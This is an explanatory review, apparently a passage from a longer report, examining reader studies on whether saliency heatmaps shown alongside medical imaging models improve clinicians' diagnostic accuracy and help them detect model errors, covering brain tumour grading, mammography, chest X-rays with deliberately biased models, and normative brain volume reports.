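Explanations raised these clinicians' trust in the model when its output matched expert opinion. In complex cases where the model was wrong, explanations rightly led experienced clinicians to trust it less, but less experienced clinicians had mixed reactions. The clinicians were answering interview questions about prepared scenarios, so their answers don't show what they would do with a patient. They broadly agreed that they knew too little about working with AI and wanted more training.

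## Do doctors read scans more accurately when they see the map?

Doctors often read scans more accurately when they see a model's answer. In studies that measured the effect of adding a map to that answer, the map usually made little or no difference, and in one study accuracy apparently fell. Many other studies report a benefit, but some compare doctors who see the answer and the map with doctors who see neither, so the answer alone could explain the whole gain.

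### Thirty-five neurosurgeons and 25 brain tumours

The most informative experiment on brain MRI is in *Evaluating the Clinical Utility of Artificial Intelligence Assistance and its Explanation* (Jin, Fatehi and colleagues, 2024), which tested a model that grades gliomas, a common family of brain tumours. Doctors decided whether each tumour was a glioblastoma, the most aggressive kind (grade IV), or a grade II or III glioma. The grade helps a surgeon choose whether to remove as much of the tumour as possible, take a biopsy, or wait.

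The 35 participants all worked in neurosurgery in Canada. Twelve were fully qualified and 23 were residents or fellows. Each received the same 25 scans in a random order. The researchers chose these scans so that the model made errors at about its usual rate, and it graded 22 correctly (88%).

To choose a map, they tested the faithfulness of 16 methods. They erased the parts of the scan that each method ranked highest and compared the model's loss of accuracy with the loss from random erasure. SmoothGrad did best, as it later did in Siegel and colleagues' brain benchmark, but it scored only 0.33 out of a possible 1. Still, a badly chosen map is a less likely explanation for a disappointing result here than in most studies.

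Every doctor graded each tumour three times, first from the scan alone, then after seeing the model's grade, and finally after seeing the coloured map. The first row of the table gives the published averages. The other rows come from adding up the individual decisions in the paper.

| | Scan alone | With the model's grade | With the grade and the map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the 35 doctors | 82.5% | 87.7% | 88.5% |
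| All 759 decisions together | 82.5% | 86.2% | 86.8% |
| 22 scans the model got right | 86.0% | 91.3% | 91.9% |
| 2 scans the model got wrong | 83.3% | 70.0% | 71.7% |

The improvement from seeing the model's grade was statistically significant (p = 0.002), but the further 0.8 points from adding the map were not (p = 0.35). With or without the map, the doctors did no better on average than the model alone.

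The first two rows differ because six doctors dropped out early, and the published average gives them the same weight as doctors who read all 25 scans. Two of the six stopped after a few scans, and their scores rose from 67% to 100% when they saw the model's grade. The second row is probably the better estimate of how much the model helped.

The last row leaves out a third scan on which the model was counted as wrong. The scan was labeled grade II or III in the collection, but the model classified it as a glioblastoma, and so did all 29 doctors who read it, at every stage. Jin and colleagues suspect that the label could be a mistake, and they checked that their main conclusions hold either way.

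### Thirteen changes of mind

The map had little effect on the doctors' answers. After seeing the model's grade, doctors changed 44 of their 759 answers, always to match the model. Of these changes, 36 were right and 8 were wrong. After seeing the map, they changed 13 answers, 9 of them rightly and 4 wrongly, for a net gain of five correct answers.

One of those five came from a doctor who read only eight scans, so it raised that doctor's score from 87.5% to 100%. It accounts for more than two-fifths of the 0.8-point average gain.

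A study of this size could miss a small benefit. A simple calculation from each doctor's scores, which the paper lists, gives a 95% confidence interval for the map's effect of about 0.3 points worse to 2 points better. The calculation accounts for differences between doctors but not between scans, so the real uncertainty is somewhat larger. A big improvement under these conditions looks unlikely.

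On the two scans that the model clearly got wrong, the map led doctors to abandon the model's answer three times and to adopt it twice. Five decisions are far too few to show whether maps help doctors catch the model's errors. Other researchers have tested this with experiments designed around wrong outputs.

### What the doctors thought of the map

The doctors rated how closely each map matched their own clinical judgment. The average was 6.1 out of 10, but one doctor averaged 1.0 and another gave every map a 10.

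A low map rating was only a weak sign that the model was wrong. The two lowest-rated maps, averaging 3.1 and 3.9, were for tumours the model had graded correctly. The maps for its two clear errors came next, at 4.1 and 5.1. A doctor who rejected the model's grade whenever the map averaged 5.1 or lower would have rejected two correct grades as well as the two errors.

The map rated 3.9 was for the glioblastoma that doctors found hardest to recognise. Six of 31 doctors graded it correctly without help, 11 with the model's grade, and 13 with the map. This was one of the map's larger gains, even though most doctors disliked this map. The improvement might have come from looking at the scan again.

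Doctors' trust in the model rose after they read its accuracy figures, before they had seen any maps. On a scale from 0 to 10, the 29 doctors who finished the survey rated their trust at 5.3 at first, 6.7 after reading the figures, and 6.6 after seeing 25 scans with grades and maps. Their willingness to use the model in practice went from 4.1 to 5.1 and then to 4.6, though the last drop could be chance. One surgeon said in an interview that doctors were "numbers people" who would accept a black box if it performed well enough.

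Before each map appeared, the 35 doctors in the survey said whether they wanted to see it. Twenty-three said yes for fewer than 30% of their scans, and five never said yes. Seven said yes for more than 70%. The doctors asked for the map more often when they disagreed with the model, and all five surgeons who gave interviews said a map was most useful in that situation. This is a decent argument for showing the map only on request instead of on every scan.

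The interviews also help explain why the map changed so few answers. Several surgeons liked that it drew their attention to small second tumours they had overlooked while concentrating on a large one. But they couldn't tell from the map what the model had found in the coloured areas. One surgeon wondered whether a patch of colour meant dead tissue at the tumour's core, then noticed that a larger area of dead tissue had no colour. "The color maps were just pretty, but they didn't explain anything," the surgeon said. This surgeon wanted a list of features in radiologists' terms, such as how the tumour took up contrast dye, how much swelling surrounded it and whether it had pushed the brain to one side.

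Another surgeon saw colour over the ventricles and outside the tumour, and refused to trust the model's reasoning even if its grade was correct. This was understandable, but the surgeon couldn't tell from the map whether the colour came from a shortcut, a suppressor region or an error in SmoothGrad's output.

### How far the tumour result carries

Each doctor had already answered twice before the map appeared. People tend to stick with an answer they have just given, so the fixed order could have hidden some of the map's benefit. Jin and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest testing other orders.

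Repeated readings could also have made the map look more useful than it was, because a third look at the same scan might correct a mistake without any help from the colours. The two effects work in opposite directions, and neither can be measured from this study. Rereading is a less likely explanation for the benefit of the model's grade, because all 44 changes at that stage were towards that grade. Doctors who were only having second thoughts would presumably also have changed some answers that already matched the model's.

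The participants were a convenience sample. The researchers contacted 236 eligible doctors through a research network and enrolled 35, none of them radiologists. They excluded anyone whose unaided accuracy was 55% or lower, to filter out people who were guessing or lacked the right expertise. The doctors worked online from scans, with no patient history or examination. Their results may not match those of a radiologist who reads tumour scans every day.

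The biggest difference for our purposes is between assessing a tumour and assessing dementia risk. A neurosurgeon can see the glioma and check whether the map's colour falls on it, and laboratory tests on the tissue have already established the correct grade. The neurologist with the 68-year-old patient has no such lesion to check against. She sees a brain that looks roughly normal for its age, a risk score and two red patches, and she may not learn for years whether the score was right.

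A map could influence her more in that situation because she has less evidence of her own to weigh against it. Researchers can't tell from tumour grading whether that influence would improve her judgment. Testing this properly would require scans from people whose later health they already know.

### Fifty-one studies with clinicians

Experiments like this are rare. The systematic review by Ud Din and colleagues, which covers research up to November 2025, includes 51 studies, 37 of which tested heatmaps or other feature-attribution methods. The median study had ten clinicians, and some had only one. Four studies took place during patient care or something close to it.

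The reviewers rated 8 studies as low risk of bias, 13 as moderate and 31 as high. These add up to 52, so at least one number is slightly off. The reviewers automatically rated any study with fewer than ten clinicians as high risk. The table gives their counts for studies that measured each outcome directly.

| Outcome | Studies | Positive | Mixed | No effect | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
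| Understanding | 33 | 25 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Trust | 33 | 24 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Decisions or accuracy | 34 | 23 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Safety | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

"Safety" here means whether explanations discourage clinicians from accepting a model's wrong answers. Hardly anyone has measured it directly, and the results are split.

The review's count of 23 positive results out of 34 for decisions or accuracy partly measures whether doctors do better with a model and its explanation together than with no help. For example, the reviewers classify the brain tumour experiment as positive because accuracy rose from 82.5% to 88.5%, but most of that rise came before the doctors saw a map. Elsewhere in the review, they correctly report that the map added no significant improvement. A hospital that already plans to show doctors the model's answer needs to know what the map adds, and the count doesn't isolate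 that.

A count like this also gives every study equal weight. Jungmann and colleagues tested four clinicians and Yang and colleagues tested nine, and both reported more accurate diagnoses in before-and-after comparisons. The Yang study is especially relevant to brain imaging because it concerned the cause of bleeding seen on CT scans. But Ud Din and colleagues rate both studies as having a high risk of bias, and in groups this small, one or two people can determine the result. Small studies with disappointing results may also be less likely to be published.

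The reviewers classify 21 of the 51 studies as technical checks or opinion surveys that did not measure whether explanations changed diagnoses, which leaves 30. Yet they count 34 studies as directly measuring decisions or accuracy, so at least four of those 34 must have measured something weaker than a change in a clinician's diagnosis.

The eight studies with a low risk of bias provide limited evidence on accuracy. The largest had 118 participants, but they weren't medical experts. Others asked clinicians for their opinions or tested whether they understood the model's output. Going by the review's descriptions, only two measured clinicians' accuracy in a controlled experiment. One was the brain tumour study. In the other, on breast cancer, more detailed explanations made clinicians less accurate. Neither found that adding a map made clinicians more accurate than showing them the model's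 answer alone.

The positive counts and the null results are fairly easy to reconcile. Many studies mainly asked clinicians for their opinions, which tend to be favourable. Clinicians are also often more accurate when a good model helps them, but few studies separated the map's effect from the rest of that help. The benefit tends to shrink in those that did.

### Reading the same scans twice

In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* (Nady, Salem and colleagues, 2026), three radiologists looked for cancer in 912 CT images, first without a Grad-CAM map and then with one. Accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%, and reading time fell by about a quarter. These results are impressive, but the comparison is weak because the radiologists did the readings with the map second.

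The second reading differed from the first in more than the map, because the radiologists had already seen the images. People usually become faster at a task when they repeat it. The paper describes no break between the two readings to let memories fade, and no comparison group that read the images twice without maps.

The map may also have revealed the model's answer. The model was right on more than 99% of these images, so a radiologist who learned to read a strong bright spot as cancer could score about as well as the model. That would be useful if the model were equally accurate in other hospitals. But the benefit would come from the model's answer, and a label reading "cancer" might have worked just as well.

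Suppose doctors score 80% on their first reading. Reading the scans again would raise their score to 83%, and also seeing the model's answer would raise it to 88%. Adding the map would leave it at 88%. A study that measured only the first and last readings would wrongly attribute the whole eight-point gain to the map.

The number of images is also misleading, because all 912 came from just 24 patients, with 38 images from each. The rise from 96.7% to 99.9% amounts to about 29 images per radiologist, so a radiologist could have produced the whole gain by changing her mind about one patient.

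Nady and colleagues could have isolated the map's effect by showing the model's answer on every image and adding the map to a random half. They could also have had some radiologists read the images twice without any map. Either design would have compared the map with something other than a first attempt. The result might still have been positive, but we can't tell from this study.

### Other comparisons with the model's answer

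Two accounts of the same study disagree on whether activation maps help doctors find spinal fractures. In *Color Shadows 2*, Natali, Famiglini and colleagues (2023) studied doctors who used the maps to look for fractures of the middle and lower spine on X-rays. Their abstract reports a "clear and positive impact" on performance. A review by Ud Din and colleagues describes the study as a crossover experiment, meaning that each doctor worked under more than one condition, and reports that adding coloured maps to the model's predictions did not improve accuracy. The abstract also refers to the participants as radiologists, while the review refers to them as orthopaedists.

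The two accounts could both be right if they refer to different comparisons. Doctors might have done better with the prediction and map together than unaided, even if the map added nothing beyond the prediction. According to a note in *Color Shadows 2*, the analysis doesn't distinguish between the kinds of explanation the doctors saw, so it would be hard to attribute any improvement to a particular map.

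For prostate MRI, the results for these maps are more clearly negative. According to Ud Din and colleagues, Gulum and colleagues tested attribution maps with ten radiologists in 2022 and found no improvement in detecting lesions. In a second study in 2024, ten radiologists found the maps hard to interpret and of no clinical use. Their main complaint was that the maps highlighted the wrong places. A different kind of explanation, built from features that radiologists already use, did better in another prostate study, but only seven radiologists took part.

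The radiologists' complaint that the maps highlight the wrong places is common, but it concerns plausibility, not faithfulness. *Spot the Relevance* (Cabitza, 2026) compared several versions of Grad-CAM and related methods on radiological images and found that the maps consistently fell short of experts' annotations. It did not measure whether doctors read scans more accurately with the maps.

The map's appearance may also affect accuracy. In an experiment with 16 clinicians, Ud Din and colleagues report that maps of finer image features, in conventional colours, led to more accurate readings than maps of broader features. If that holds up, some studies may have found no benefit more because the maps were poorly displayed than because showing maps to clinicians doesn't help. The result needs a larger test, because a researcher who tries enough combinations of colour and detail will find one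 that performs best by chance.

The breast cancer study is the one in which extra explanation seems to have made clinicians less accurate. *The impact of AI explanations on clinicians' trust and diagnostic accuracy* (Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak, 2025) varied how much explanation came with a model's advice. According to Ud Din and colleagues, the 28 clinicians received a plain suggestion, a confidence score, a map of the tumour's location, or a more detailed map with confidence values. More detail made the display harder to understand and left trust unchanged, and accuracy was lower than with the plain suggestion.

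A clinician with limited time could plausibly do worse when she has to interpret several pieces of information instead of one. The experiment can't show that importance maps caused the harm, though, because its explanations combined locations with confidence values. A tumour-location map also shows where the model predicts the cancer is, not which regions drove a risk score. And the review describes the decline as a fall in accuracy in one passage and in "diagnostic agreement" in another. These could differ considerably, because a clinician who stops agreeing with a wrong model becomes more accurate.

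### Maps in working hospitals

In their review, Ud Din and colleagues rely most on *Deployment of artificial intelligence for radiographic diagnosis of COVID-19 pneumonia* (Carlile, Hurt and colleagues, 2020) for evidence of what doctors do during a busy shift, which experiments with prepared scans can't show. They report that 45 emergency physicians in the study did not change their diagnoses when they saw Grad-CAM maps on chest X-rays, and they treat this as a real-world check on more hopeful laboratory findings.

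Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, two emergency departments in San Diego gave doctors a coloured overlay alongside ordinary chest X-rays. For a month, research assistants contacted doctors during their shifts and asked three short questions about the tool. They collected responses on 202 X-rays from 45 doctors. In 41 responses (20%), the doctor said the overlay had contributed to a decision.

These doctors could name more than one kind of decision, and 12 responses mentioned the treatment plan, 11 further tests and 6 the final diagnosis. Several reported that the overlay had led them to order COVID-19 tests that came back positive for patients who might otherwise have gone undiagnosed. Some also said it had picked up faint signs of pneumonia that they had missed.

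Most doctors surveyed by Carlile and colleagues said the tool made no difference to most decisions, while a minority said it did. The survey does not show whether the overlay affects accuracy, because the study never measured whether the doctors' diagnoses were correct with or without it. Doctors could also decline the survey, so those who answered may have been unusually keen on the tool or unusually critical of it.

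The overlay coloured each pixel by the model's estimate of the probability of pneumonia at that spot. It showed the model's answer but not how the model had reached it, so it was also not an importance map in the sense used here. A doctor who ordered a test because of a red area was responding to a possible finding, much as she would if a colleague had pointed to the same place.

The most positive result from a clinical setting comes from Liu and colleagues (2025), who used a model to grade narrowing of the carotid arteries, which supply the brain, from ultrasound videos. In their review, Ud Din and colleagues report that diagnoses improved significantly across three hospitals. Doctors could use the tool while examining the patient, which may have made it more helpful than a coloured picture that arrives later. But the review does not place this study among the eight with a low risk of bias.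 It also doesn't report how doctors performed when they saw the model's grade without the explanation, so the grade alone could account for all of the improvement.

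## Do the maps help doctors notice when the model is wrong?

In experiments so far, doctors have tended to follow a model's wrong answers, and adding a map has rarely made a measurable difference. This is a serious problem for the main safety argument for maps, which is that a map that adds nothing when the model is right would still be worth showing if it stopped the neurologist from believing a brain age of 75 that came from a blurred scan.

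The US Food and Drug Administration has asked developers to make a model's logic as transparent as possible so that clinicians can review the reasoning behind its answers, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

### Trusting the right answers

The argument that the maps improve safety works only if doctors who see them accept the model's correct answers more often than its wrong ones.

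| | Doctor accepts the answer | Doctor rejects the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Model right | Correct decision | Under-reliance |
| Model wrong | Over-reliance | Error caught |

Over-reliance is also called automation bias. Doctors' trust is calibrated if it rises when the model is right and falls when the model is wrong. A survey of doctors' general trust in a model can't measure whether that trust is calibrated.

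Suppose a model answers yes or no on 100 scans and is right on 80 of them. The table compares how a doctor does with the answer alone and with the answer plus each of two hypothetical kinds of map.

| | Right answers accepted (of 80) | Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | All answers accepted | Doctor's errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No map | 72 | 6 | 78 | 14 |
| Persuasive map | 76 | 14 | 90 | 18 |
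| Informative map | 76 | 3 | 79 | 7 |

The doctor accepts more answers and makes more errors with the persuasive map. The informative map halves her errors while barely changing how many answers she accepts. The persuasive map would probably still score higher on a trust questionnaire. This is one reason not to be too reassured by the mostly positive results on trust in the review by Ud Din and colleagues, whose few results on safety were split.

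Average accuracy can mislead too. If the model were right on 95 scans out of 100 and the doctor accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as before, the persuasive map would cut her errors from 11 to about 8. A study of a very accurate model could therefore find that a map helps doctors even though it makes them worse at catching the model's mistakes. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* gave doctors only correct advice, with or without marks on the image, so the benefit it reports doesn't show whether the marks affect over-reliance. To measure that, researchers have to include wrong advice and report the results for it separately.

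### A model trained to be biased

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) reports the largest such experiment, which recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause.

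Each clinician saw two patients without help and six with a model's scores. Three of those six had scores from a reasonably accurate model, and the other three had scores from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model gave high pneumonia scores to patients aged 80 or over. Another, according to Live Science's *Biased AI can make doctors' diagnoses less accurate*, overestimated heart failure in patients with obesity. The researchers randomly assigned about half the clinicians to see heatmaps with the scores.

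Unaided, the clinicians' accuracy was 73.0%. The table shows how it changed with each kind of help.

| | Score only | Score and map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

With the biased models, clinicians who saw maps were 2.3 points more accurate than those who saw only scores. The 95% confidence interval runs from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better, so the maps may have helped a little. Even a gain of 7.2 points would have left the clinicians less accurate than they were with no model.

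This result is discouraging because the clinicians had a fair chance of spotting the errors from the maps. The model biased by age actually predicted age, though the researchers presented it as a pneumonia detector, and its maps highlighted features such as bone density instead of the lungs. Axios' *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023) reports that the map for the model biased by weight highlighted body fat. A shortcut on a brain scan would often be harder to see, because it can lie in the same tissue as the disease.

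However, the participants were not radiologists, who might have been quicker to question a pneumonia score based on the collarbones. Each clinician also saw only three biased scores, mixed with better ones, which would make it hard to work out that a model was responding to age. Live Science reports that explanations appeared only for scores of 50 or more out of 100, so the maps could not have helped clinicians notice a disease that the model had missed.

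### Wrong grades on mammograms

Radiologists reading breast X-rays (mammograms) also followed wrong suggestions. In *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions* (Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues, 2023), 92 radiologists graded both breasts on 15 mammograms, a total of 2,760 decisions, using a standard scale from 1 to 5 for how suspicious a breast looks. Of the 30 suggested grades, 8 were deliberately wrong.

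Some radiologists could see only the suggestion, some could also open a heatmap, and some could open a heatmap and a chart of features such as a lump's shape and margin. The rest had all of these aids, and most of that group first watched a video that praised AI, criticised it or did both.

The radiologists gave the correct grade 78% of the time when the suggestion was right and 28% of the time when it was wrong. They all saw the same suggestions for the same cases, so the wrong suggestions may have fallen on harder mammograms, which could explain part of the gap. But the radiologists' errors tended to match the errors in the suggestions in size and direction, which difficulty alone would not explain. The heatmap, the chart and the videos each made no significant difference to the radiologists' errors.

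Over-reliance accounted for only about half of the radiologists' errors. Based on the published percentages, they made roughly 975 wrong decisions, about 445 of them on breasts for which the model's suggestion was right. In those cases, they had either rejected the right grade or never opened the suggestion. A display that only made them more suspicious of the model could have increased these errors.

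A senior radiologist drew the heatmaps by marking the areas most likely to look diseased. The participants believed they came from real software, but there was no model, so they were not importance maps. Six of the eight wrong suggestions were off by only one grade. A map can mark the correct lump whether the model grades it 3 or 4, so these maps gave the radiologists little help in spotting such an error. The experiment is good evidence that doctors follow wrong suggestions even when shown a map, but weaker evidence about how a faithful map would affect them.

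### When the map comes before the answer

In most reader studies, the doctor sees the model's answer before the map or together with it. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2025) showed the map first. The participants were 54 student radiographers and 40 qualified ones. (Radiographers take X-rays, and in Britain some also write the diagnostic reports.) Each participant looked for fractures or other abnormalities in X-rays of arms and hands, then saw a Grad-CAM map, and finally saw the model's diagnosis with its stated confidence. The model had done well in the laboratory but was right on only 12 of these 21 examinations.

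| | No help | After the map | After the diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model right | 49.2% | 49.2% | 62.6% |
| Model wrong | 62.3% | 58.8% | 57.5% |

Seeing the map did not improve participants' accuracy when the model was right. When the model was wrong, their accuracy fell by 3.5 points after they saw the map, though this drop could be due to chance. On X-rays with a real abnormality, accuracy fell by about eight points after they saw the map, a statistically significant drop, and recovered once they saw the diagnosis. Some participants may have found a fracture and then changed their minds because the map pointed to the wrong place.

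The students were more easily misled. When the model was wrong, their accuracy fell by 9.6 points from start to finish, compared with 4.3 points for the qualified radiographers. Both groups' trust in AI dropped by 0.7 points on a five-point scale during the study, so they seem to have noticed that the model was poor, but people who know that a model is often wrong can't tell from that alone which of its answers to reject.

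These numbers are rough. Each participant saw only three examinations, and more than 40% used a mobile phone. Participants judged single images before and after seeing the map, but the whole examination after seeing the diagnosis, so some of the final improvement could come from seeing every view.

### Where doctors look

If doctors use explanations to check doubtful advice, they should look at them more when the advice is unsafe. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 19 intensive-care doctors in a simulated ward. The doctors wore eye-tracking glasses while choosing doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure, a task that did not involve reading scans. Each doctor picked a dose, saw a safe or unsafe recommendation beside four kinds of explanation, and then kept or changed the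 dose.

The doctors' eyes settled on the AI screen 962 times on average when the advice was unsafe and 704 times when it was safe. Nearly all of the difference came from looking at the recommendation itself. Their eyes settled on each explanation an average of 94 times with unsafe advice and 75 times with safe advice, but the study was too small to tell whether that difference was real.

The researchers also measured how far the advice moved each doctor:

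$$\text{influence}=\frac{\text{final dose}-\text{first dose}}{\text{recommended dose}-\text{first dose}}$$

An influence of 0 means the doctor ignored the advice, and 1 means the doctor adopted it completely. Influence had no clear relationship with how often the doctor looked at the screen. The doctors rated the explanations as useful, at 3.2 out of 4 on average, but their ratings of individual explanations did not match how much they looked at each one.

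*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, another simulation, found that doctors stopped unsafe recommendations more often than safe ones, though they let some unsafe ones through. They looked more at the recommendations when these were unsafe, but didn't look more at the explanations. They were presumably relying on their own knowledge of safe doses. The neurologist can't check a brain age the same way, because she can't tell by looking at a scan that 75 should have been 69.

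### Why don't the maps give errors away?

One explanation is that a map shows a location but not a reason. This fits the chest X-ray experiment, in which clinicians had to infer from highlighted bones that the model was estimating the patient's age. It also fits the mammograms, where the error was usually in the grade rather than the location. If this were the whole problem, giving reasons should help. The radiologists who could open the chart of features did no better, but they looked at it for more than two seconds in only 9% of cases, so the idea remains largely untested.

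How sensible a map looks is also a poor guide to whether the model's diagnosis is right. The best evidence is from Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2024). *Reporting radiographers' interaction with Artificial Intelligence* studied 12 experienced radiographers qualified to write diagnostic reports. Where the radiographers saw an abnormality, they disagreed completely with the location on the Grad-CAM map in 45.8% of 144 judgements. Yet the model's diagnosis matched their consensus on 26 of 30 examinations. In three of the other four, the consensus was that there was no abnormality to locate, so most of the rejected maps must have accompanied diagnoses that the group agreed with.

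The radiographers' trust tracked their agreement with the map (a correlation of about 0.58 in strength) more closely than their agreement with the diagnosis (0.37). The exact size of the first figure is doubtful, because the paper bases it on 645 ratings although only 144 concerned images with an abnormality. Still, if trust depends on how the map looks, it will drop for many correct answers. This did little damage in the study, since the radiographers were experts who could see the fracture for themselves and said they would change their minds in only 2 of 216 cases.

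Specialists' judgements of dementia diagnoses showed the same mismatch as the neurosurgeons' ratings of the brain tumour maps. In *Explaining graph convolutional network predictions for clinicians*, specialists judged a model's diagnoses of Alzheimer's disease, mild impairment or normal cognition in five cases, all of which the model had classified correctly. They accepted the diagnosis but not the reasons given for it in 14% of responses, and rejected the diagnosis in 15%.

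A map can also highlight an unexpected area for a good reason. In *Algorithmic transparency and interpretability measures improve radiologists' performance in BI-RADS 4 classification*, the breast-imaging study by Jungmann and colleagues, the model responded mainly to the border between a tumour and the surrounding tissue, while the radiologists concentrated on the lesion itself. They found the heatmap unintuitive, and the heatmap alone didn't improve their accuracy. Whether they changed a diagnosis depended most on the model's stated certainty. The study included only four radiologists, but it suggests that a stated percentage can easily influence doctors more than a map does.

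Doctors do look at the maps, but there is no good evidence that they look harder when the model is wrong. In the mammogram study, radiologists opened the heatmap in 83% of the cases where they could, usually before they opened the suggestion, and kept it open for about 13% of the reading time, or roughly ten seconds. The intensive-care doctors also looked at every explanation several times more than chance would predict. Doctors may still misunderstand what they see. Ud Din and colleagues cite a study in which 27 ophthalmologists often overestimated how well they understood such displays.

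The two largest experiments don't support a more worrying possibility raised by Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues, that a sophisticated explanation makes the model seem competent whatever the explanation contains. If it did, doctors with maps should follow more wrong answers than doctors without them. But the maps made no detectable difference on mammograms, and with the biased chest X-ray models the clinicians who saw them did slightly better, if anything.

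Two smaller studies described in a review by Ud Din and colleagues give the idea some support. In Gallée and colleagues (2024), explanations based on image attributes and typical examples made six clinicians more confident in the model's predictions, whether those predictions were right or wrong. In Bergomi and colleagues (2025), ten clinicians judged predictions of whether patients would need hospital care, with explanations that included SHAP. According to the review, they agreed with the model 86% of the time, and the researchers took this as a sign of uncritical acceptance.

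That 86% is hard to interpret. The review describes it in one passage as the rate of agreement with the model across all formats of explanation, and in another as the rate on deliberately misclassified cases. Agreeing that often could be sensible across all cases if the model is good, but would be alarming on cases it got wrong. The review also gives no rate for clinicians who saw predictions without explanations, so we can't tell whether the explanations caused the agreement.

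The simplest explanation for the results of the larger experiments is that the model's answer is the main influence on doctors, and that once they know it, seeing the map does little to help or hurt their judgment.

Some evidence suggests that explanations can help doctors notice errors. *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine*, a review that isn't limited to imaging, found 13 studies of whether explanations improved clinicians' performance. Five found an improvement, six no effect and two a decline. In two studies, clinicians trusted the model less when its wrong advice came with an explanation, as we would expect if explanations make errors easier to notice. The ten radiologists in *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, who staged lung cancers, also said that explanations helped them confirm or challenge a model's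 recommendation, though this is their opinion rather than a count of the errors they caught.

### Making doctors weigh the answer

Some researchers have tried to reduce over-reliance by changing what doctors see rather than by improving the map. Ud Din and colleagues found only two studies with clearly positive results on safety, and Federico Cabitza led both.

In one 2025 study, ten clinicians saw evidence both for and against a diagnosis. According to the review, they were better at trusting the model when it was right and doubting it when it was wrong, and their diagnoses were more accurate, than when they saw the usual single prediction. For our patient, such a display might show her enlarged ventricles as evidence for the diagnosis and her hippocampus, which is a normal size for a woman of 68, as evidence against it. An importance map that keeps its plus and minus signs already contains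 similar information.

The other study, from 2024, showed 16 clinicians similar past cases up front, instead of a coloured overlay that justifies an answer afterwards. The researchers call this "frictional" AI because it deliberately makes the doctor do some of the work. Accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%, mostly among specialists. The review reports no sign of complacency.

Ud Din and colleagues suggest that both designs work because the doctor has to compare alternatives instead of just looking at a highlighted area. This is plausible, but a gain of 2.1 points among 16 people is small, and both results come from one research group. A proper test would randomly assign many more doctors to see a map, arguments for and against, or the model's answer alone, and would include enough wrong answers to compare how many each group caught.

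A recent experiment with written explanations is a reason for caution about the theory. In *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy* (Spitzer and colleagues, 2026), radiologists used a large language model, the kind of software behind chatbots. Step-by-step explanations helped them rely on the model more appropriately, but a list of possible diagnoses, which also invites doctors to compare alternatives, made them more likely to follow wrong suggestions.

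## What other ways are there to tie a score to anatomy?

Developers can show a doctor how a patient's brain compares with healthy brains, which diagnosed patients it resembles, what change to the scan would change the score, or how uncertain a measurement is. Some of these displays come closer than an importance map to what the neurologist wants to know about her patient. Researchers have tested few of them with clinicians, with mixed results. A tool that matches scans with those of diagnosed patients improved readers' odds of a correct diagnosis, but reports that compare brain volumes with healthy people's did not significantly change accuracy in ordinary clinic patients.

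### Is the region unusually small?

A normative brain volume report needs no risk score. Software measures each region on the patient's scan, works out the size expected in a healthy person of the same age, sex and head size, and expresses the difference in standard deviations:

$$z=\frac{\text{measured volume}-\text{expected volume}}{\text{standard deviation among healthy people}}$$

The 68-year-old patient's hippocampus measures 3.0 cubic centimetres, and the average for women her age is 3.2. If the standard deviation is 0.3, her z-score is −0.67, and about a quarter of healthy women her age have a smaller hippocampus. A brain-age model could still rely heavily on her hippocampus, and the importance map could colour it red. The neurologist couldn't tell from that map that the hippocampus is an unremarkable size. She could tell from the volume report, but that report wouldn't show what the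 model used.

Some products plot each region on a bell curve. Others colour areas with significantly less grey matter than expected, and these pictures look so much like importance maps that a clinic showing both would need to label them clearly.

*Impact of normative brain volume reports on the diagnosis of neurodegenerative dementia* (Hedderich, Schmitz-Koep and colleagues, 2022) tested coloured brain volume reports on 112 consecutive patients with suspected dementia at a Munich hospital. Two trainee neuroradiologists read every MRI scan with and without the report, in random order and four weeks apart, which avoids the practice effects that weaken many reader studies. The study used a specialist's reading of an FDG-PET scan, which shows how much glucose each part of the brain uses, as the correct answer.

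| | Reader 1, scan alone | Reader 1, with report | Reader 2, scan alone | Reader 2, with report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diseased brains recognised (of 57) | 43 | 33 | 29 | 32 |
| Other brains correctly cleared (of 55) | 34 | 47 | 45 | 45 |
| All correct (of 112) | 77 | 80 | 74 | 77 |

With the report, each reader gained three correct answers, which could easily be chance. The first reader judged more people healthy, correctly clearing 13 more but missing 10 more with disease. The second reader became significantly more confident about whether disease was present, despite gaining only three correct answers. The two readers agreed more often about whether a brain was diseased, but less often about whether the pattern looked like Alzheimer's disease.

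The product compared patients with only 26 healthy people, aged 41 to 81 with an average age of 57. With a group that small, the estimated standard deviation is typically off by about 15%, and few of the 26 can have been close to our patient's age. A larger reference group might have produced a more useful report. The same research group did find that the reports improved accuracy in an earlier study, which used a pre-selected group of patients and focused on telling one neurodegenerative disorder from another.

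Very few studies have tested the diagnostic accuracy of products cleared for sale in Europe, according to a 2021 review by Pemberton and colleagues that Hedderich and colleagues cite. Most of the research instead tests how well the volume of a single structure, such as the hippocampus, separates groups of patients or matches ratings made by eye. So a report can contain accurate measurements with little evidence to support its use in a clinic.

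### A separate age for every part of the brain

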